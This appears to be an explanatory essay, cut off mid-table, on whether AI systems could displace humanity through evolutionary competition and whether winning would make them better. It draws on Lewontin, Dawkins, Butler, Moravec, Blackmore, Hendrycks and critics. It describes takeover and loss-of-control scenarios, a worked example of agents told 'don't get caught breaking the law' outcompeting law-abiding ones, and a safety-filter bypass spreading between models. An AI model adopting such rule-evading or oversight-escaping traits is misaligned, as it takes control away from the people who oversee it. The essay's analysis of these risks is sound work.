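# Could AI displace humanity through evolutionary competition, and would its victory show that it is better?

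## What does it mean to say that AI could displace humanity through evolution?

To say that AI could displace humanity through evolution is to predict that AI systems could take humanity's place in roughly the way one species takes another's. AI systems differ from one another, and people and programs copy some of them more than others. Over many rounds of copying, the systems best at gathering knowledge and power would spread. This could happen without anyone planning it and without the systems bearing anyone ill will. Some people also judge that successors who won in this way would deserve their place, or that their arrival would be a step forward for the world. That judgement needs support beyond the prediction itself.

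Serious scientists defend this prediction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon produce AI "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". In an announcement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Szathmáry warned of a new "major transition" in evolution, in which such AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". Biologists reserve the term "major transition" for rare changes in how life is organised, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

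### Natural selection without biology

Evolution here means evolution by natural selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. The geneticist Richard Lewontin worked out what the process requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
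2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.
3. **Differences in fitness.** Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called Lewontin's summary of evolution by natural selection perhaps the most commonly cited, but thought it could be improved and offered two new formulations. Lewontin reworded the summary in 1985, calling the conditions both necessary and sufficient. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces that passage.

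None of these conditions requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring took after their parents through culture. The conditions also don't require a fight over scarce resources, because "competition" can mean only that one type multiplies faster than another. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

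*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) introduces its version of the argument with a non-biological example of evolution, web browsers. Browsers varied in their features. Chrome, for instance, came to offer tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions. Browsers also inherited features, because each release kept most of the previous one and rival companies borrowed from one another. And users downloaded some browsers far more than others. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer for a while by making certain websites depend on it and preventing users from removing it, but it became slow and incompatible, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

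Programmers wrote those features on purpose, whereas mutations in DNA are random. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, but whether it is could greatly affect where evolution goes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces the random walk of mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, in which each generation of AI chooses the next.

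Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies, or stays in use, in a given environment, so it makes no sense to ask which of two variants is fitter without specifying the environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiply in a tube with its building blocks and a copying enzyme. One mutant could resist a chemical that interferes with copying. When that chemical was in the tube, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, and with enough building blocks, the mutant would outnumber ordinary RNA by about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

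Harris uses "fitness" to mean reproductive success, which is not a measure of worth or even of usefulness. His model is about what happens when an AI's reproductive success doesn't match its value to humans.

### Replicators, memes and goals

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. Genes are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an "interactor" as an entity that interacts "as a cohesive whole" with its environment, so that some replicators get copied more than others. A gene's interactor is usually the organism that carries it. For AI, the replicator might be the stored program and its trained parameters, and the interactor might be the running system, though the match is loose.

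In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) argued that genes are not the only replicators on Earth. He coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. His examples included tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes, and ways of making pots. *Gene and Meme* adds money, financial institutions and scientific theories. Memetic evolution is change in culture and knowledge through the copying, variation and selection of memes.

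His best non-human case was a New Zealand bird, the saddleback. On one island the males had about nine songs between them, and a young male picked up his songs from neighbours and not from his father. Now and then a bird copied a song wrongly, and other young males learned the new version accurately enough for it to last for years. That is variation and inheritance with no genetic change anywhere. For fitness, Dawkins suggested that one could gauge a popular tune's success by counting the people who whistle it in the street. (The count would tell you nothing about whether it is a good tune.)

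Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about how faithfully memes get copied, since people who pass on an idea usually change it a little. He was more confident that culture already evolves at a rate that leaves the gene "panting far behind". He was also more confident that when conditions allow a new kind of replicator to copy itself, it will tend to take over and begin an evolution of its own, which need not serve the old one. Genes, for example, built the brains in which memes live. The AI argument adds a further step, in which memes live in actual computers. Dawkins wrote in 1976 that the computers in which memes live are human brains, but he was using "computers" figuratively, because memes then had no literal computers to live in.

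Unlike memes and browsers, the systems in this argument act. A system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its actions well by assuming that it pursues some outcome, whether or not it is conscious. Dawkins was careful to call purpose a metaphor when he wrote about genes "trying" to increase their numbers, and natural selection has no aims either. But an AI system may well have aims in the sense defined here.

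How literally to take this is a matter of dispute. The position of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is that goal-directedness can never be an objective measure, because attributing goals to a system only tells us how well a certain kind of model fits it. Other researchers measure it anyway. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a system does at a task with how well it could have done by using its abilities to the full:

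goal-directedness = (actual score − baseline score) / (full-ability score − baseline score)

The baseline is the score of a system that makes no use of its abilities. Suppose that random moves produce a tower of two blocks, that a system's skills would allow twelve, and that it builds ten. It has added eight blocks to the baseline out of a possible ten, so its goal-directedness on that task is 0.8. A clumsier system that builds six blocks, the most its skills allow, scores 1. Goal-directedness is therefore different from ability, and an AI system would need plenty of both to displace anyone. The system's particular goal matters too. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with the wrong objectives may still look helpful, because helpful behaviour serves those objectives too.

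### Extinction, loss of control and loss of importance

People who talk of AI "taking over" or "replacing us" may mean quite different outcomes. Extinction means no humans are left. Loss of control means humans are alive but can no longer steer events, including those that decide how they live. Loss of importance means little depends on humans any longer, so the economy, science and government would run as well without them. Hendrycks mentions all three, and Szathmáry's phrase "replace or at least dominate" covers two of them.

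Humans could lose their importance without losing control if they lived as shareholders who did no work but still owned everything, voted and gave the orders. They could also lose control while remaining important, if machines ruled them but still needed them for repairs. Extinction could come from a war or a virus that left no AI system in charge.

AI would displace humanity if humans lost control over what happens on Earth to AI, whether or not they went extinct. Extinction would be the most extreme form of displacement. Losing importance might lead humans to lose control, since it is hard to see what would keep people in charge of a world that doesn't need them. But this is a claim about politics and power, and it doesn't follow from the definition of displacement.

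### Butler's letter of 1863

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he moved to New Zealand, and in late 1862 published a dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius".

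Butler began by observing how quickly machinery had advanced, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while plants and animals had hardly changed. He sketched a natural history of "mechanical life", in which watches might one day drive clocks to extinction and useless leftover parts reveal a machine's ancestry. He suggested that machines had developed through their usefulness to people, as animals and plants had through natural selection. He asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that we were building it ourselves by giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves every day. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

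Butler predicted that machines would displace humans without driving them extinct. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better domesticated than they had in the wild. The machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them. In the terms used above, humans would lose control but keep their importance. However, machines were already helping to make machines, and Butler saw that this dependence would end if their "reproductive organs" ever developed fully, which he thought very remote.

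He recommended "war to the death", with every machine destroyed at once. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, that only proved that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

Butler may not have meant all of this seriously. He reworked the idea for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and when some critics took the chapter on machines as mockery of Darwin, he wrote to Darwin to apologise. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called it an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun", and said he had put it in the book to show how easy it is to make an absurd proposition plausible. So Butler is weak support for the prediction, and people who cite him as a prophet should probably mention the letter. But even if he didn't believe the argument, he set it out clearly, and it contains most of the parts of the modern one.

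### The argument in steps

Put as a list of premises with a conclusion, the modern argument runs like this:

1. Culture changes faster than genes do.
2. AI systems can carry culture, and improve it, without people.
3. AI systems vary, people and programs copy them, and they compete.
4. That competition favours the systems that gather knowledge and power.
5. Humans cannot keep up with those systems.
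6. So AI systems displace humans.

The first premise comes almost directly from Dawkins, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later built his own case for machine successors on it. By itself it threatens no one, because culture has always needed human brains to carry it, and people could use whatever culture gained. The second premise removes that protection. The third applies Lewontin's conditions to AI. Those conditions guarantee that some traits will spread but not which ones, so the argument needs a separate claim about which traits win. It also needs the claim that humans fall behind, because knowledgeable, powerful AI systems might coexist with people who were just as knowledgeable and powerful.

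The premises have to hold together. Someone who gave each of the five an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would end up giving the whole chain about 33 per cent. That would still be an enormous risk, and it is also a long way from inevitability. (Displacement might come about by some other route as well, which the figure leaves out.)

Nothing in the list implies that displacement would be good. The best-known defenders of that further claim are the AI successionists. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a journalist's definition of them as people "who think that artificial intelligence is our rightful heir" and who would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. Torres finds the label too narrow because many others who want posthumans to take over from our species want them to be transformed human beings. Someone can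 think displacement would be good without predicting that evolution will bring it about, because people could decide to hand over the world to AI systems that would never have won it by competing.

If AI systems outcompeted us, that would not show that they were better than us, only that they were good at winning that competition. Spiegelman's mutant RNA took over in one tube and gained nothing in the other, and nobody would say that its success made it morally better. To get from "fitter" to "better", one needs another premise about what makes a being or a world worth having, and evolutionary theory does not supply one. Even if AI systems were better than us, that might not be enough to show that humans should step aside. Butler's letter describes machines without jealousy, greed or guilt, superior to us in self-control as well as in power, but still calls for their destruction.

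## Does culture evolve faster than genes, and could it do without people?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that culture was already evolving faster than genes and would continue without people once machines could maintain it. He described a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has swept humans away and their own machines have replaced them.

### Moravec's argument and forecast

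Moravec began with how living things store what they have learned. For about three billion years genes held nearly all of it, and testing a new design meant growing a new body. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn. *After Life* (1989), an article Moravec adapted from the book, calls learning a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try many behaviours in the body it already has. Some animals could pass on their discoveries by example, and people could pass them on by talking. Foresight then let people reject a bad idea without trying it. Printing and later inventions sped culture up again, until modern societies were rediscovering in years techniques that had taken biological evolution millions of years to produce.

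All of this still required human bodies and brains, but machines were doing more every year to maintain culture. Moravec expected them eventually to know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job".

Moravec also estimated when computers would match the brain. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated roughly ten times a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such update. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions per second, roughly the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000, and got 10 trillion instructions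 per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty, or around 2030.

Moravec thought that cheap general-purpose robots might be possible by 2000, and that "superb intellectual capabilities" would be on sale by 2030. The robots were late, but the second date has held up much better, since companies were already selling such capabilities in 2026. He may have been partly lucky, because he expected them to come from people who wrote programs to imitate conscious reasoning. Today's leading systems are instead made of neural networks, which he thought were at their best on simple learning of the kind that slugs do. His calculation also covered only computing power, and machines that reproduced themselves would need factories and power stations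 as well.

### Genetic takeover

Moravec presented the idea in 1987, at the first conference on artificial life, in a paper called *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. He borrowed "genetic takeover" from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow who was trying to explain how life began. Cairns-Smith thought DNA and RNA were too elaborate to have arisen by chance, so he suggested that something simpler, crystals of clay, came first. A growing crystal might copy the irregularities in its structure, then break into pieces that also grew. If some irregularities helped crystals to grow or survive, clay could evolve.

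Some crystals might then have helped to form organic molecules that were useful to them. Once those molecules carried heritable information of their own, they could gradually have taken over the clay's functions and performed them better, until the clay was no longer needed.

The online essay *Genetic Takeover* points out that nothing has to translate the old hereditary material into the new one in this process. The old material only has to keep the organism going while the new one evolves inside it, much as a booster rocket lifts a spacecraft and then falls away. In Moravec's version, genes take the place of clay as the old material, and culture is the new one. Human genes built the brains in which culture developed, but machines wouldn't need the human genome to carry on without us.

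The biological precedent is shaky. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects other scientists' views of the clay theory. The physicist Paul Davies wrote that it had very little experimental support, though he thought the principle of genetic takeover was sound. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected the theory because nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. Szathmáry now warns that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans, so he evidently doesn't think that warning depends on the clay theory. Genetic takeover therefore describes how one kind of inheritance could replace another, but it gives us no track record for estimating how likely that is. People, unlike clay, can also notice a takeover happening and respond to it.

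### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore reached a similar conclusion by way of memes. On her account, genes were the first replicator, and they built the brains of an ape that learned to imitate. Imitation created the second replicator, memes. Humans then built machines that also copy information, and these created a third. Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, defined this third replicator as digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She had proposed the idea in a 2008 TED lecture and later changed the name, as her page *Tremes* records.

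By this definition, the test is whether machines do the varying and selecting as well as the copying. In 2010 Blackmore granted that people still did most of the varying and selecting. Her main example of machines doing it was the search engine, which assembles a new combination of pages for every request. This isn't a very good example, because a list of search results usually leaves no descendants. A coding agent that writes several versions of a program, tests them and keeps the best one for other programs to reuse comes much closer to meeting the test.

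Blackmore and Moravec disagree about what drives the process. Moravec expected machines to design their successors, which he thought would free culture from its "limiting Darwinian roots". Blackmore thinks that mindless selection drives the process and that designers have much less control than they believe. In *The Next Replicator* (2015) she suggested that humans might become like mitochondria, which were once independent cells and now supply energy inside larger ones. Humans would then be displaced without going extinct. She was sure that we could not keep control of the machines, because we want what they give us too much to refuse it. This is a guess about how people will behave that doesn't follow from evolutionary theory.

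### How fast does culture change?

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, in a passage that Tyler reproduces, Dawkins wrote that cultural evolution is "many orders of magnitude" faster than evolution in DNA. The anthropologist Charles Perreault looked for evidence of this and found only anecdotes, some of which suggested the opposite. For example, Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change from one year to the next.

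Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The technologies came from the archaeological and historical record, and included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes, daggers and longhouses. He used only simple measurements such as length and thickness, and expressed both sets of rates in a unit called the darwin:

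rate in darwins = ln(later average ÷ earlier average) ÷ time in millions of years

If arrowheads become 42 per cent longer in 1,000 years, for example, the rate is ln(1.42) ÷ 0.001, or about 350 darwins.

Both kinds of rate look faster over short periods than over long ones, so Perreault fitted a line to each set and compared them over equal periods. These are the typical changes he found:

| Period | Technologies | Animals' bodies |
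|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

So culture was faster, but nowhere near many orders of magnitude faster. Measured in darwins, it was about one and a half times as fast over a year and nearly six times as fast over a millennium. When Perreault measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years, culture was faster over every period.

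Dividing change by time can mislead. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, showed that rates will almost inevitably seem to fall over longer periods, because plotting them against time means plotting a fraction against its own denominator. They recommend looking at accumulated change instead. Perreault's main result still holds on this measure. When the period lengthens from one year to 1,000, the accumulated change, measured in logarithms, grows about 16-fold for technologies and about 4-fold for animals.

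Perreault's data probably also miss the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists often can't tell a very rapid change in a people's tools from the arrival of a different people. He warned that norms, institutions and modern information technology might evolve differently from pots. His rates also measure change rather than improvement, since a pot can get thicker without getting better.

Eight years later Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues published *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020), which seemed to say the opposite. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their four sets of data:

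- 17,094 songs from the American Hot 100 chart between 1960 and 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels from 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008

The team tracked cultural traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels, and compared them with traits in Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail. The cultural and animal traits changed at about the same pace. Leroi attributes this to people's taste for the familiar with a little novelty added. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, begins to sound fresh again and returns to the charts, so the many shifts in taste mostly cancel out.

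The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because of the animals used. Perreault told Inside Science (*Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?*, 2020) that Lambert's animals breed about once a year, and that culture should be compared with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi replied that a year is also a fair estimate of a pop song's generation, the time it takes for one song to inspire another. But he agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects had changed faster than human biology does. Lambert's animals were also famous for evolving quickly, since biologists had studied them in the hope of seeing evolution happen.

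The period matters too. Perreault's fitted lines imply that over 50 years, the span of the song data, technologies change only about three times as fast as animals. Then there is the choice of culture. Lambert's team had no data on computers or phones, and Leroi expected that these would turn out to evolve very fast indeed. Even pop music may be picking up speed. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts…*, concluded that cultural change is speeding up. (A process can accelerate and still be no faster than a finch's beak.)

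Everyone here agrees that culture changes faster than human genes, which is all Moravec needs for the first part of his argument. But humans adapt through culture too, and can learn to use a phone without any genetic change. Whether machines could outcompete people therefore depends on whether machines can absorb and extend culture faster than people can.

### Counting generations

Hendrycks argues that they will, partly because evolution depends on the number of generations and not on absolute time. He thinks that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. The sums for a life of 80 years are simple:

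| What reproduces | One generation | Generations in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | About 27 years | 3 |
| A family of AI models, if its developer replaces it regularly | Four months | 240 |
| An AI agent's prompt (its written instructions), if a program copies it regularly | One hour | About 700,000 |

However, a count of generations measures how many opportunities there are for adaptation, not how much takes place. If every copy of the prompt is perfect, the last will be identical to the first. Hendrycks himself cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation, which means that the rate is zero when there is no variation.

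Even where there is variation, how far a line adapts depends heavily on the size of each step. Suppose that engineers make each new family of models 5 per cent better at some task than the last. After 240 generations the models will be about 120,000 times as good (1.05^240). Now suppose that one in 10,000 of the prompt's hourly copies contains a lasting improvement of 1 per cent. Over 80 years there will be about 70 of these improvements, and together they will make the prompt about twice as good. I have invented these rates, but they show how a line with nearly 3,000 times as many generations could adapt far less.

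More time doesn't necessarily bring more change. De Lisle and Svensson simulated populations under selection towards a fixed optimum and found no relationship between elapsed time and how far the populations had diverged. Fast selection can also act only on results that appear quickly. For example, an hour is long enough to find out whether a program runs, but not whether a drug is safe.

Hendrycks's figure for hardware also needs care. He notes that microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and concludes from the lower number that an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second it spent thinking about what to say. The arithmetic is right, since a million seconds is 11.6 days, but, as he says, the conclusion holds only if all else is equal. It is very far from equal, because one tick of a processor is a tiny step and a brain takes enormous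 numbers of steps at once.

According to Moravec, computer components in 1989 already switched at least a million times faster than neurons, yet he estimated that the Cray 2 had only one ten-thousandth of the brain's power. It would have needed almost three hours to do what a brain does in a second. Computers have improved enormously since then, and an AI system can now read a book much faster than any person. But the speed of its components doesn't tell us how much faster it thinks, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the growth of cells in a laboratory experiment.

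### Criticisms of memetics

Many researchers who study culture reject the idea of memes altogether. Blackmore quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two leading figures in the field, as saying that "cultural variants are not replicators". She thinks she has answered the critics. Whether or not she has, the strength of their objections changes when software carries the culture instead of people.

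One complaint about memes is that they have no clear units. It's hard to say whether a religion is one meme or thousands. A computer file has a definite beginning and end, so it's clear what gets copied, even if it's unclear what the file contains. A language model stores its skills and habits together in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply cut out one skill or habit and copy it alone. An unwanted trait could therefore spread by being in the same file as a useful one.

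Critics also argue, as Dawkins worried, that people copy ideas too inaccurately for selection to build on them. This objection doesn't apply to stored programs, which computers can copy exactly. It is somewhat more relevant when developers train a new model on the output of an old one, because the new model reproduces the old one's behavior only approximately. Even then, Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents.

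The third objection is that people change ideas on purpose. Perreault gives this as one reason to expect culture to evolve faster than biology. But it weakens any prediction about where culture is heading, because the outcome then depends on what the people making the changes want. The objection is stronger for software, because exact copying removes most accidental variation, and a person or a program deliberately introduced most of what remains. Anyone who says that evolution will push AI in a particular direction has to explain why the designers won't push it in a different one.

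Moravec's argument could hold even if memetics failed completely. It depends on knowledge building up and changing without any change in genes, and Richerson and Boyd, who study cultural evolution, don't deny that this happens.

### AI's share of the work in late 2026

Blackmore's remark that people still did most of the varying and selecting was true in 2010, but by late 2026 it was out of date in at least one important place. AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including code used to build their successors, and were doing a growing share of the research. They had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

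The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the knowledge, since someone also has to decide what is worth building and whether it works. People still made many of those decisions and ran the factories and power stations. Moravec's condition was that machines should maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. In late 2026 they did a good deal of the work of improving themselves, though with human help, and much less of the maintenance and reproduction.

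## Does natural selection act on AI systems, or do people breed them?

In late 2026 people still decided which AI systems to train, sell and withdraw, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. But a company that keeps choosing the more cautious of two systems may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, and its choices will then matter little. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks such competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. His critics think he is mostly describing breeding, which they say produces different results from natural selection.

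### Hendrycks's three conditions

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet each of Lewontin's conditions, beginning with variation. He expects many systems to spread gradually, one task at a time, and doubts that a single one will suddenly outpace all the others. Systems also differ because armies want them for defence, companies want them for profit, and private users adapt general models to their own purposes. Variety can even improve results, because different models that pool their answers tend to make fewer mistakes than one model alone.

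Hendrycks prefers the word "retention" to "inheritance", because he thinks each version only has to resemble the last, and nothing has to reproduce. Even a model trained from scratch will resemble its predecessors, because developers reuse the designs, data and training exercises that worked before. Retention is also compatible with rapid progress. If AI changes beyond recognition in a year, it may have done so through many versions that each resembled the one before.

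Differences in fitness are the easiest to find, because people copy, imitate and use some systems more than others. Hendrycks expects accurate and cheap systems to do well. Systems that only appear useful may also do well, since buyers can't always tell the difference.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, legal systems and musical genres, which nobody expects to displace humanity. He answers that many evolving things can't act, can't exist without people, or hardly compete with us. That seems right, but it means the danger depends on what AI systems can do, as well as on which of their traits spread.

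Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions in an appendix, which he takes from Godfrey-Smith. A trait will evolve by natural selection if it varies, if it helps to cause individuals to leave more information behind, and if later generations retain the variation "without developmental bias". A developer who removes an unwanted trait from every new version introduces this bias, so the trait may become rarer even though the systems that have it leave the most copies.

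### The Price equation

George Price, who had once worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, found a way to add these effects together after he took up evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes his equation in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **z** is the amount of some trait that a parent has, and **z̄** is the average over all parents.
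- **Δz̄** is the change in that average from the parents' generation to the offspring's.
- **w** is a parent's relative fitness. It is the share of the offspring generation that descends from this parent, divided by the parent's own share of the parents' generation. Its average is always 1.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring.
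- **Δz** is the difference between a parent and its own offspring.
- **E** means the average over all parents, so E(w × Δz) is the average of those differences, with the fitter parents counting for more.

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term, which biologists call transmission, covers everything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything until someone supplies the fitnesses. Gardner reports that critics compare it to a footballer saying his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side, and he replies that a child learning the game does need to know this. For AI, the useful lesson is that selection is only one of the equation's two terms. Frank (2012) notes in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that many people who apply the equation drop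 the other term, and that critics have often attacked them for it.

Suppose half of a population of AI agents have strict constraints, such as "don't break the law", and the other half have loose ones, such as "don't get caught breaking the law". Both instructions are Hendrycks's examples, but the numbers that follow are invented. Let z be 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, so the mean of z, written z̄, is the share of loose agents. In each generation, a loose agent leaves 1.1 copies on average and a strict agent leaves 1.0.

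The average agent leaves 1.05 copies, so the relative fitness of a loose agent is 1.1 ÷ 1.05, or 1.048, and that of a strict agent is 0.952. The average of w × z is 0.524, and the average of w times the average of z is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.024. If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the share of loose agents rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. The ratio of loose agents to strict ones grows by a tenth each generation, so after fifty generations it is 117 times as large, and about 99 per cent of the agents are loose.

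Now suppose that developers find 5 per cent of the loose agents in each new generation and correct them. The transmission term becomes −0.05 × 0.524, or −0.026, which slightly outweighs the 0.024 from selection. The share of loose agents falls from 50 to 49.8 per cent, and goes on falling until it reaches 45 per cent, where the two terms cancel. Other rates of correction lead to very different results:

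| Loose agents corrected in each generation | Share of loose agents in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 8% | 12% |
| More than about 9.1% | 0% |

The last figure depends on how much the loose constraints help. If loose constraints gave an agent a 50 per cent advantage instead of 10 per cent, developers would have to correct a third of the loose agents in each generation to eliminate them. If the advantage were only 1 per cent, correcting 1 in 100 would be enough.

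An earlier paper in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), describes this kind of equilibrium as a balance between "selective improvement and transmission decay". With AI, the roles may be reversed. Selection could be spreading the trait that people don't want, while people use transmission to repair the damage.

The dispute is about which force is stronger, and nobody has measured either for the AI industry as a whole. Hendrycks accepts that the risk is a question of degree. *Evolutionary Pressures*, from his AI Safety Book, says only that such pressures will "likely" apply to AI over the coming years. The example also assumes that loose constraints are an advantage, which is a separate question. Developers could delete agents as well as correct them. If they deleted a tenth of the loose copies, the fitness of loose agents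 would fall from 1.1 to 0.99, and selection would start to favour the strict ones.

### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base the most developed reply to Hendrycks on this power to decide what counts as success. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they agree that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think these conditions are a bare minimum and that a process which meets them can be more or less Darwinian.

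This idea comes from Godfrey-Smith, who in a 2009 book placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is one way a population can resemble the standard cases of natural selection. In those cases, copying is accurate but imperfect, and small variations are plentiful. Small changes in design mostly bring small changes in success, and success depends on an individual's traits rather than luck. Other populations lie near the edge of the space. Empires, for example, can grow at one another's expense without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without varying.

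Boudry and Friederich think that AI is some distance from the standard cases of natural selection, partly because its lines of descent merge. An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents, so animal lineages branch like a tree. AI developers borrow from rivals and old projects as well as from their own latest model, so AI lineages keep rejoining after they split. They say that natural selection then "loses traction", since a lineage can't keep an advantage that its competitors have copied.

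I don't think this point helps their argument much. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich mention, and this speeds the spread of antibiotic resistance. Borrowing may only mean that selection acts more on the parts of AI systems than on whole systems. A trick for getting round a safety filter could spread from one family of models to another even if the family where it began died out.

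Their argument about foresight is stronger. Engineers partly understand what they are building, so they can predict which changes will help, and can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution has to modify it a little at a time. Engineers' foresight also affects which systems survive, and Boudry and Friederich consider this effect more important. Even if all the variation were random, the results would depend on what people selected for.

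Most AI products run on models from a small number of companies, so they descend from few lineages. That gives selection little variation to act on, and luck counts for a lot, since one company's models may spread only because it owns the most chips. Having few lineages also means having few breeders, which should make control easier, though a flaw that one of them misses will turn up in thousands of products. The prompts, tools and extra training that customers add to these models vary far more, so selection has more to act on there.

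### Domestication

Darwin used breeding to introduce his readers to natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich return to that example. A population is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. If it escapes and starts to breed freely, it has gone feral. Domestication is a matter of degree. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call them incompletely domesticated.

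Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions because dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. They say he shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

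Hendrycks had partly answered this in his appendix. He wrote that people's choices are mostly "a function of competition", because anyone who picks a less competitive system for safety will lose to someone who doesn't. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even when people make the decisions. He added that breeding often comes too late, since people can't easily withdraw a system once they depend on it.

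He is right that competition limits what a breeder can do. But what wins in a market depends partly on what buyers want and what the law allows. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which have competed for decades while flying became much safer. Passengers cared about safety because their own lives were at risk, regulators enforced it, and an airline with a bad crash could go bankrupt. This reasoning is less comforting when the person who chooses the system isn't the person it harms, as when someone buys an AI system to commit fraud.

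Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits of domesticated systems depend on the breeders, not that domestication makes AI safe. People bred some dogs for fighting, and an army could breed AI systems for killing while keeping complete control over which ones it copied. Boudry and Friederich also grant that AI is a harder case than aviation, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works.

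An AI system that designed its own successors would fit neither description. People wouldn't be breeding it, but its evolution wouldn't be blind, and it could be very fast. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Conditions change, so that a different behaviour now leads to the fastest growth, and only one individual in 10,000 already has it. The question is how long the population takes to eliminate 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth:

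| What individuals can do | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Only inherit their behaviour (Darwinian) | 145 |
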